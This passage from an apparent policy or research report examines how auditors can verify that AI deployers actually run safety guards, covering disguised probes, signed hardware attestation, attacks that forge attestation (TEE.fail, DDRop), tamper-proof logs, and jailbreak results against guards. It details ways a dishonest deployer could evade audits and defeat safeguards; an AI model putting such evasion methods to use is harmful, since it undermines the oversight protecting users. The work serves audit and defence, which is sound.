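This protocol would do little to verify a guard, because the deployer knows that the whole list belongs to an audit. An unfair lender exposes its bias if it answers the list honestly, but a deployer that usually skips its guard can run it on the whole list and appear to comply. Canaries, which are test prompts sent from ordinary accounts, are more useful here. The auditor could repeat them in a declared audit and see whether the service blocks more of them the second time.

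A deployer may also pass the checks if it knows when they will happen. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports to an auditor over 12 rounds. The company reports honestly in rounds that it knows the auditor will check and inflates its figures in the others. If the company knows the schedule, the auditor sees no discrepancy, even if she chose the rounds at random. When she keeps the schedule private, the discrepancy shows up. If she secretly checks four of the 12 rounds and the company inflates its figures in three, she has about a 75% chance of checking at least one of those three.

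### Probes that look like ordinary messages

The obvious remedy is for auditors to test under conditions that the deployer can't distinguish from normal use, as Volkswagen's investigators did. Unannounced inspections are already common in data protection. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a paper on checking whether companies have removed people's data from their models, cites inspections by EU and French authorities. It analyzes the audit as a game in which neither side sees the other's choice.

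Some tests of models are already designed not to stand out, including the one by Zhu and colleagues that uses real users' prompts. *KBF* asks harmless factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones the model reliably gets wrong, and can generate new ones for each audit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* instead repeats a handful of multiple-choice questions many times. This is cheap and also gives an estimate of how much traffic a reseller diverts, but repeated questions are harder to pass off as ordinary use.

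Guards are harder to test covertly because they let most everyday messages through, and AP-Test's probes start with strings of tokens that no customer would write. The auditor needs natural probes, meaning harmless messages that the guard wrongly flags. With a copy of the guard, she could search for them in a large private collection of real messages, shared with the senders' consent.

A deployer that skips the guard to save money would have trouble recognizing such probes, because they differ from other messages in being flagged by the guard, and the surest way to find that out is to run it. A cheaper filter might still pick out many of them, and the deployer can tolerate false alarms. If it ran the guard on a tenth of all traffic, including everything that looked remotely like a test, it would still avoid most of the cost. The auditor's probes therefore have to resemble the messages the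 deployer considers least suspicious. A deployer that wants to please certain customers can evade the checks more easily, by running the guard on everything and ignoring the result for those customers. To catch that, the auditor needs accounts that resemble those customers' accounts.

### Attestation on request and attestation by default

In the Telegram demonstration by Jin and colleagues, users could request a signed record in the chat. A dishonest service could answer such requests from the protected machine and send everyone else's messages to a server with no guard. Every signature would be genuine, but the service would know from the requests which replies someone intended to check, so even a thousand valid signatures would not show that the guard ran on the unsigned replies. Requesting the record after the reply has arrived doesn't help much, because the deployer could wait for the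 request before running the guard, as it could with a proof.

A better arrangement is for the service to sign every reply and for the user's software to reject any reply without a valid signature, much as Apple's devices refuse to send requests to unlisted servers. But a deployer that supplies the user's app can remove this check in the next update, so someone independent has to inspect the app too. Business customers who connect through a developer interface can write their own check.

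Users need to check only some replies, as long as the deployer can't predict who will check. A few thousand silent, random checks by users' apps would probably expose a deployer that left the signature off one reply in 1,000. But a customer who wants to avoid the safeguard will use software that accepts unsigned replies, and won't complain. Other users' checks can't reveal this. An inside auditor could look for it by comparing the number of signed replies with the number the deployer billed for.

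### Logs that the deployer can't revise

Random recomputation resists selective compliance if the deployer publishes hashes of all its conversations and the guard's verdicts before the auditor chooses which conversations to rerun. The deployer can't treat the chosen conversations differently, because it has already committed to all of them.

The deployer could still leave conversations out of the log, so the auditor should check that it includes the ones from her own accounts and compare its size with billing records. A public log also prevents the deployer from showing one version to the auditor and another to users.

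The auditor should also decide how much evidence the deployer must supply. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the auditor tolerates a larger discrepancy when a report rests on fewer cases, because small samples vary more. If the true rate is about one half and the auditor allows only for sampling error, her tolerance is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and about 10 points for 100 cases. She would then flag a 5-point discrepancy in the larger report but accept it in the smaller one. A company could therefore hide an inflated figure by reporting on fewer cases, so Burnat and Davidson propose a minimum sample size.

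An inside auditor can also search the software for a rule that exempts certain customers. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which developers manipulate a model to pass an audit. It concludes that an auditor with the code and training data can detect that a developer edited the model's parameters by hand, which queries alone can't reveal. But if the developer instead trained many models and submitted the most convenient one, even an auditor who retrained that model from the same code and data would find nothing wrong. A deployer could similarly try several versions of a guard and keep the one that does best on the auditor's usual tests, which would leave no exemption rule to find.

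### Negligent and determined deployers

Nearly all these methods can catch a negligent deployer, given enough samples that reach the faulty servers. Far fewer work against a deployer that is determined to cheat:

| Method | Negligent deployer | Determined deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that look like tests | works | fails |
| Private, ordinary-looking probes from many accounts | works | works only if the deployer can't pick them out |
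| Attestation on request | works if requests reach the faulty servers | fails |
| Attestation of every reply, with software that refuses unsigned ones | works | works for people who use such software, if the hardware is sound |
| Recomputation from a log published in advance | works | works for logged conversations, but doesn't show when the guard ran |
| Inside audit | usually works | depends on finding the unguarded route |

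The main uncertainty about outside testing is how well a deployer can tell good probes from ordinary traffic. Published trials don't settle this for guards. For example, the cheating services in *API-TAIL* chose at random which requests to divert to a cheaper model and didn't try to spot the auditor.

A blind trial could measure how well a deployer can pass the checks while skipping the safeguard for other users. One team would run, say, 60 copies of a research service for volunteers, each with an openly released guard. It would assign each copy to screen everything, to skip 5% of messages at random, or to skip 5% while trying to screen every probe. A second team would test all 60 from ordinary accounts without knowing the assignments. The organisers would count how often the second team reached the right verdict and what share of its probes the first team recognised. If the first team recognised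 hardly any probes, a 200-probe audit should catch nearly all the copies that were trying to evade it. If it recognised four in five, the audit should catch about one in seven of those copies.

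## Whether the hardware's signature can be trusted

Signing every reply stops a determined deployer only if the deployer can't forge the signature. How hard the signature is to forge depends largely on who has physical possession of the machine.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that a TEE separates three roles: running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. If a hospital rents a protected server from Microsoft, for example, Microsoft runs the chip, Intel secures it, and the hospital controls the data. The hospital mainly wants to keep Microsoft out of its records.

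An auditor of safeguards worries that the deployer might forge the record. A deployer that owns its servers runs the chip and chooses the software, so only the chip maker's engineering can stop it. The deployer can open the case, reinstall old firmware, and take as long as it likes.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel and AMD defend against an attacker who controls all of the host's software, and against some simple physical attacks, but not against active tampering with the hardware. An attestation also gives no evidence of where the chip is.

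The auditor has a further problem that the hospital doesn't, since the hospital only needs the machine that holds its records to be sound. An ordinary attestation check accepts a signature from any genuine, up-to-date chip, so a deployer that extracts the key from one chip can sign for all its servers.

### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, which describes how they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. With those keys, they could sign reports about software that had never run in a TEE. Their second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed for the attack at about 15 minutes.

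On AMD's newest server chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing key of a program in the protected virtual machine, not the chip's own attestation key. The program's key could still be enough to fake a guard's record if the deployer saves time by letting the measured program sign each reply itself, because anyone who extracted that key could sign unscreened replies on another computer.

The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads with no protection at all, including one behind a chat interface for a language model. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that Nvidia's GPU protection works only together with a TEE on the main processor, so a break there undermines both. Probing the GPU itself is much harder and could easily destroy it, so a guard on an H100 is only about as safe as the main processor.

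A second attack, published in September 2026, may suit a dishonest deployer even better. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from $159 of parts, excluding labour and development. Installing it takes one brief visit to the machine, and the rest of the attack is done in software. On Intel's system, the researchers started their own virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a trusted program, and the hardware signed that measurement. A deployer could use this to run its service without the guard while the hardware signs the measurement of the version with the guard. The forgery worked even in Intel's stronger memory-protection mode. The device also defeats AMD's memory protection, but the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel.

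Equipment at these prices won't deter a company. A large deployer that saved $3 million a year by skipping its guard, as in the earlier estimate, would recover the $1,000 spent on equipment in about three hours. The need for specialists, and the risk that one of them talks, are probably better deterrents.

### Attacks by software alone

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different signing key from this secret for each firmware version, so that someone who breaks old firmware can't sign as if the machine were up to date. An attacker who has the root secret can derive the key for any version and sign as if the machine were running it.

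AMD responded that the first step of the attack was an old problem. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) states that firmware has blocked that step since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on its first step.

This is a reasonable answer for a customer whose cloud provider keeps its firmware current. It doesn't help an auditor, because the chip's owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret, and then sign reports as if the chip were running the latest version. An attestation identifies the processor model, so the auditor's simplest defence is to reject all reports from Milan chips.

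Newer chips have had software problems too. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that lets whoever controls the hypervisor alter a protected AMD virtual machine or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a way to read data from such machines, which threatens the secrecy of a guard's weights more directly than the accuracy of its record.

An attacker can also divert the connection without forging the signature. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into an attack in which a user's software checks a legitimate server but sends encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp is among the affected systems. Signing each message and reply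 should limit the damage for a guard. The compromised server could read the message, but it couldn't produce a valid record for an unscreened reply unless it also had a signing key.

### What the chip makers have fixed

Neither Intel nor AMD has offered a fix for the physical attack TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the company still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption in existing chips through an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

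A vendor may still fix an attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that in December 2025 the company released firmware against another physical attack that it considers outside its threat model.

Companies usually patch software flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released or planned fixes for a flaw that could compromise a protected machine's integrity on some recent products. For at least one earlier flaw, AMD also made the attestation report show whether a machine had the fix, so a verifier could reject machines without it.

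An auditor would have to allow deployers some time to update their firmware, because she would fail many honest ones if she required the newest version from the first day. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of flaws in Intel's older SGX technology, found that hardware vendors took almost two months to release patches.

### Ways to make up for an untrusted owner

Each of the main proposals asks the verifier to trust someone in addition to the chip maker:

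| Proposal | Whom the verifier also has to trust |
|---|---|
| Rent the machine from a cloud company | the cloud company and its technicians |
| Prove which site the machine belongs to | whoever keeps the list of machines |
| Run the guard on several vendors' hardware | at least one of the machines' owners |
| Revoke leaked keys | whoever is supposed to notice the leak |
| Inspect the machine | the inspector, and whoever watches the machine between visits |

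#### Rented machines

A deployer that rents its hardware has no physical access to it. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party that would lose far more from a discovered attack than it could gain. This is plausible when the deployer is a two-person company with a Telegram bot, since a cloud provider such as Amazon gains nothing from helping it skip a safeguard. The prototype by Jin and colleagues ran on Amazon's Nitro, where Amazon signs the attestation itself. Its users therefore have to trust Amazon, but they don't have to worry about the developer physically tampering with the hardware.

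The assumption is weaker for large deployers. Google and Microsoft run AI services in their own data centres. Google and Amazon have also invested heavily in Anthropic, so a cloud company may benefit from its tenant's savings.

#### Proof of Cloud

Renting a machine doesn't make the signature trustworthy if the deployer can sign with a key from a machine in its own office. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term "Proof of Cloud" for cryptographic evidence that the attesting hardware is in a facility run by an identifiable provider.

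Google offers a simple version, a public registry of the chips in its protected servers. Flashbots, a blockchain company that employs Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, has added a check against this registry to its verification software. A key extracted from a deployer's own chip would fail the check because Google wouldn't have listed that chip.

Intel has specified a version that any hosting company could use. The provider signs a token for each machine in its inventory, and the verifier compares the token with an identifier in the attestation. When the Ritual employee wrote the essay, Intel had not released the software for this, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Rezabek and colleagues built a third version on Google Cloud, using evidence from a second security chip that the provider certifies. Their system also checks the hypervisor on machines where the tenant controls it.

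The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain companies, has people verify in person that a given provider controls a given machine. The essay notes that this doesn't scale well, since someone has to check each processor. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Phala, Secret Network and Flashbots among the alliance's members. These companies build on TEEs, so they have a commercial interest in people trusting the results.

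All these methods rely on an up-to-date list of machines. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a colluding operator could take a listed machine out of the building, and it would keep passing the check until its token expired or the provider updated its records. Phala advertises that its customers can detect and revoke relocated hardware immediately, but revocation still depends on someone noticing the move.

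Proof of Cloud also gives little assurance when the deployer owns the data centre. If Google is the deployer, proof that the machine is at Google's site only shows that it is where the auditor worries about tampering.

#### Several machines, several owners

A deployer could run its guard on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and the user's app could require both to sign the same text and verdict. A flaw in one company's chips would then not be enough to forge a record. But a deployer that owns both machines can attack both, and Chuang and colleagues used their device against both companies' chips. The two machines therefore also need different owners.

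The Ritual employee points out that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. Integrity improves because one honest operator can expose a false result. The arrangement therefore suits an openly released guard much better than a secret one. Users' messages would still be at risk in both places.

#### Revocation and inspection

Chip makers and verifiers can stop accepting a key once they know it has leaked. But a deployer that extracts a key from its own machine won't tell them, and its forged reports will look like genuine ones. In Intel's scheme, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity and invalidates its old token. Resetting helps an owner recover from an attack by someone else, but a dishonest owner has no reason to do it.

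A surprise inspection might find the DDRop device, because it has to be in the machine when the deployer forges a measurement. Inspections are less useful against TEE.fail, because the deployer can remove the equipment once it has the key and keep signing elsewhere.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. An inspector could examine new machines on delivery, seal them, put them under surveillance, and publish their identifiers. Doing this for a large fleet would be a lot of work, but a deployer might need it only for the servers that run its guards.

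### What a valid signature is worth

A valid signature is strong evidence when the concern is a careless deployer rather than a dishonest one. If an engineer loads the wrong settings, the measurement changes, and nobody is trying to hide the change. The main mistakes are leaving something important outside the measured software, like the guard that Jin and colleagues ran through an outside service, and accepting firmware with known flaws.

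A dishonest tenant is harder to rule out. If it rents an ordinary virtual machine, it can't reach the hardware or the hypervisor, so it can't carry out the attacks above on that machine. A valid signature is then good evidence if the verifier also checks the hardware's location and the cloud company isn't helping the tenant. Without the location check, the tenant can sign with a key from hardware it owns. A tenant that rents a whole physical server may also control the hypervisor, which is enough for an attack like Mior.

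If the hardware's owner is dishonest, the signature alone isn't much better than the owner's word. An auditor who trusts neither the owner nor anyone watching the machines would need a proof of the computation, which doesn't depend on the chip.

A forged signature can still expose the owner later. Suppose each signature covers the guard's identity, the message and the reply, and a user keeps a harmful reply that the owner signed without running the guard. An auditor with a copy of the guard can run it on the same text. If her copy clearly blocks the reply, the signed record is false, and she has found this from one conversation instead of 200 probes. The false record is also better evidence of intent than a missing refusal, because an engineer might forget to install a guard but is very unlikely to forge a measurement by accident. She would first have to rule out a flaw in the wrapper, and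 this method works only on replies that the guard would have blocked.

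## Whether proof that a safeguard ran shows that it protects

Even if the hardware is sound, the deployer is honest, and every reply comes with a valid signature, a user knows that the named guard screened her conversation but not how often that guard is wrong.

Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, the guard in their own attested system, on examples from the ToxicChat dataset. It flagged 54% of the unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54), and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.59).

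At those rates, the guard would stop 540 of 1,000 unsafe messages and let 460 through, each with a valid signature. It would also block about 375 harmless messages, because only 59% of the 915 messages it blocked would be unsafe. False alarms would make up a much larger share of flags in ordinary traffic, where unsafe messages are rarer than in the test. The guard wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless examples in the test, so if one message in 100 were unsafe, it would raise about 10,900 false alarms for every 1,000 unsafe messages, and only one flag in 21 would be correct.

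The main model would refuse some of the 460, so not all of them would lead to a harmful reply. But a dishonest developer could also defeat the guard on purpose, because the guard is public and the developer can practise on a copy. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer words false advice to get past the guard. The agent misleads users with this advice and still presents a genuine proof.

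### The case for testing outcomes

A harmful reply does the same damage whichever component failed to stop it, which is a good reason to test a system's outputs instead of its components. For example, one deployer might run Llama Guard 3 on every message and stop 540 of 1,000 unsafe ones. A second might advertise a guard that catches 90% of unsafe messages but secretly skip it on a fifth of them, and so stop 720. A check on components would pass the first deployer and fail the second, although the second deployer's users are safer.

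A rule that requires a specific component can also keep a weak one in use. OpenAI added a new kind of guard for GPT-5.6, the activation classifier, which checks the main model's internal calculations for warning patterns and can pause a reply while a second check decides whether it is harmful. For the next model, Astra, the company worked more on the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous series. A rule based on GPT-5.5's classifiers would have required neither improvement, and might have delayed both if new components needed approval.

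Government testers have also repeatedly defeated safeguards that were running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

In two tests on models released six months apart, breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. The second model's safeguards offer real protection, since a novice would probably need far longer than an expert. But both systems could have produced equally valid signatures, and a user who checked them would not have learned which was about 40 times harder to break.

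The Institute's later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. According to OpenAI, the testers found universal jailbreaks for its cyber safeguards in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the Institute expects further testing to find more. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases.

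### Why outcome tests are not enough

Two outcome tests of the same model can seem to disagree. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than 100-fold, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. But the Institute had broken GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in hours.

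Both results may be right. The Institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and they saw the classifiers' labels during testing, while a real attacker sees none of this. An outcome result therefore means little unless it is reported with the testers' access, their budget and the date of the test.

Outcome tests also become outdated quickly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. The new prompts presented harmful requests as professional work, so the drops probably reflect harder prompts as well as newer ones. Still, anyone who chose Qwen3Guard-8B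 for its public score would have badly overestimated its protection against requests like these.

Replacing the old prompts makes results harder to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores in its earlier system cards generally can't be compared with those in its latest ones.

An outcome test covers only the harms that testers thought to try, and it can easily miss a rare failure. A system that fails on 1% of test prompts has about a 5% chance of handling 300 of them without a failure. Like an inside audit, an outcome test also applies only to the system as it was that day.

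Component checks can show that an earlier test result still applies. If the testers needed seven hours to break a system in March, and the hash shows that the same system is running in June, the result still holds, except for attacks invented since March. But the hash has to cover everything that affected the result, which is more than a guard's name and weights.

### How protection can change under the same name

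#### Thresholds

Raising the threshold above which a guard blocks messages weakens it, as with the Azure filter. Suppose a guard scores each message from 0 to 1, and 900 of 1,000 unsafe messages score above 0.5 but only 600 score above 0.8. A deployer that raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets 300 more unsafe messages through.

If the threshold is in a settings file that the hardware measures at startup, a change to the threshold is easy to detect. But *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform in which each request can have its own threshold and list of forbidden categories, without a restart. The startup measurement would stay the same even if those settings became more lenient.

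#### Policy text

Some guards read a written policy along with each message. *LPG* (2026) tested three such guards with and without their policies, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. (Llama Guard 3 scored 56 on unsafe content in the trial by Jin and colleagues.) The guards scored 26.9, 55.1 and 56.6 with their policies. Without the policies, all three scored less than 6 because they judged nearly everything safe.

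An auditor can't tell exactly what a guard will do by reading its policy. When researchers deleted only the rule that a message had broken, the guard DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in just 36% of cases, even though the message was now acceptable.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four AI judges on reworded policies that annotators had certified as having the same meaning as the originals. The rewording changed some verdicts, and the number varied by judge and policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the most consistent of the four under one policy and the least consistent under another. It may therefore be useful that a policy's hash changes with every edit, even one that preserves the meaning.

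A policy's definitions matter as much as its wording. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four groups for Claude Fable 5 and blocks two of them, "prohibited" and "high-risk dual use". The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. If Anthropic moved penetration testing to the low-risk group, users could get help that Fable 5 now refuses, even though the safeguard would keep the same name.

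#### Exemptions

A deployer can keep a safeguard unchanged but change which users it applies to. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are again one model with two levels of safeguards. A hash of the weights would therefore be the same for both.

OpenAI gives vetted security and biology researchers looser restrictions, and its thresholds for acting against an account vary by product. It also trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting, which it applies to accounts it considers risky. Testers can get the widest exemptions. In one series of tests, AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off completely.

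#### The kind of traffic

A guard can also become much less effective when the deployer uses it for a new purpose. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard built to screen prompts and replies, had F1 scores of 9.83 and 4.26 out of 100 on two tests that used records of AI agents at work. A deployer that tested such a guard on a chatbot and then used it with an agent would have very little protection, even though the guard's hash would be the same.

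### What the signed record has to cover

The signed record described earlier for a secret guard covers the guard (h_G), the message (x) and the reply (r). If settings can vary from one message to the next, the record needs two more items:

d = Hash(h_G, h_P, a, x, r)

Here h_P is the hash of the policy text, categories and threshold that the guard applied to this message, and a is the account's access level, such as "standard" or "vetted researcher". The wrapper has to record the values it used, not a default from a file.

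| What can change | What the record or the measured software has to include |
|---|---|
| threshold | the value applied to this message |
| policy | the exact text, and the template around it |
| exemptions | the account's access level, and a hash of the list of exempt accounts |
| response to a flag | the code that blocks, rewrites or reroutes the reply |
| use of the guard | the product, and whether the guard screens chat or an agent's actions |

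The deployer can publish only the hashes and show an auditor the policy and the list of exempt accounts. A user who has never applied for special access would know that something was wrong if her record read "vetted researcher".

Activation classifiers are harder to verify because their inputs are the main model's internal activations. An auditor with a copy of the classifier alone couldn't rerun it on a stored conversation. A mathematical proof would have to include much of the main model's computation, so proving only the guard would save much less computation. Hardware attestation could still work, but it would have to measure both models together.

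### Estimating errors in conversations nobody may read

Even a complete record doesn't show how often the guard is wrong about real users' messages, and privacy rules often stop auditors from reading them. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a second model to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct. The second model learns from public examples with known answers, and a deployer could then run it on private traffic without anyone reading the messages.

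They tested this on three openly released guards and 13 datasets, always using a dataset the predictor had not learned from. The guards missed between 46% and 59% of the unsafe examples on average, though many of the datasets consist of deliberate attacks. For the weakest guard, a predictor that assumed every verdict was correct would have been right 58% of the time. The best predictor, GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples, was right 84% of the time.

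The guard can give only two verdicts, so reversing each one the predictor marks as wrong would give a guard that is right 84% of the time. The predictor is in effect a better guard, but it is probably too expensive to run on every message.

The method ranks verdicts well by how likely they are to be wrong, but it estimates a guard's overall accuracy poorly. Among the predictors that gave a probability, even the best calibrated was off by about 20 percentage points on average. An auditor therefore shouldn't report the predictor's average as the guard's accuracy. She could use the predictor to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong, then ask the users involved for permission to read their conversations. If privacy rules keep the text even from the predictor, it has to work from scrambled fingerprints of the messages and loses most of its advantage.

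### Combining the two kinds of check

Several authors have proposed parts of a scheme that uses both kinds of check:

1. An evaluator tests the whole configuration, including the policy, thresholds and exemptions, and reports what it catches, what it wrongly blocks and how much effort it takes to defeat.
2. The deployer fixes that configuration with a hash, and the evaluator publishes the hash with the results.
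3. Users' software or an auditor checks that the live service has the same hash.
4. The evaluator repeats the outcome tests on a schedule, with new prompts as well as old ones.

The attested audits by Schnabl and colleagues already link the first three steps for a main model. Brundage and colleagues would add the continuing checks. For developers who can't afford their own evaluation, Jin and colleagues suggest adopting a guard that others have already tested. Users would then insist on proof that the developer runs a guard researchers currently consider best practice, so the list of acceptable guards would have to keep changing.

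Each kind of check makes the other easier to interpret. Suppose a guard caught 90% of test prompts in March and catches 70% in June. If its hash is unchanged, the deployer hasn't weakened it, and the drop must come from new prompts or new attacks. If the hash has changed, the evaluator can run the March prompts again to see whether the update made the guard worse.

### When safeguards change faster than audits

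Deployers update their safeguards often, and sometimes must do so urgently. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal and would refine them afterwards. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to deal with newly found jailbreaks.

If a full evaluation takes three weeks and the deployer updates every four, the live version has a finished evaluation only a quarter of the time. With weekly updates, the live version never has one. This can happen even when a company and its testers cooperate, as in the GPT-5.5 case, where the Institute could not verify the final configuration.

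A rule that allowed only evaluated configurations would delay improvements to safeguards. Before GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI used automated attacks to search for universal jailbreaks. Under the best jailbreak, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off and 10.0% with the original safeguards on. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, it completed none. If the original safeguards had already been evaluated and deployed, the rule would have required OpenAI to keep using them until evaluators had finished testing the improved version.

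A regulator could instead allow emergency updates under certain conditions. The deployer would immediately publish the new hash, marked as provisional, and run an automatic test inside a TEE, which would sign the result. The test would use old attacks to check whether the update had reopened a known vulnerability, and harmless requests to check whether it blocked too much. It would not reveal new vulnerabilities that the update had created. A full evaluation would have to follow within, say, 30 days.

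A deployer might be tempted to call every change an emergency. The public list of hashes would make this easier to detect, because anyone could count the days in the past year that the service ran on a provisional version.
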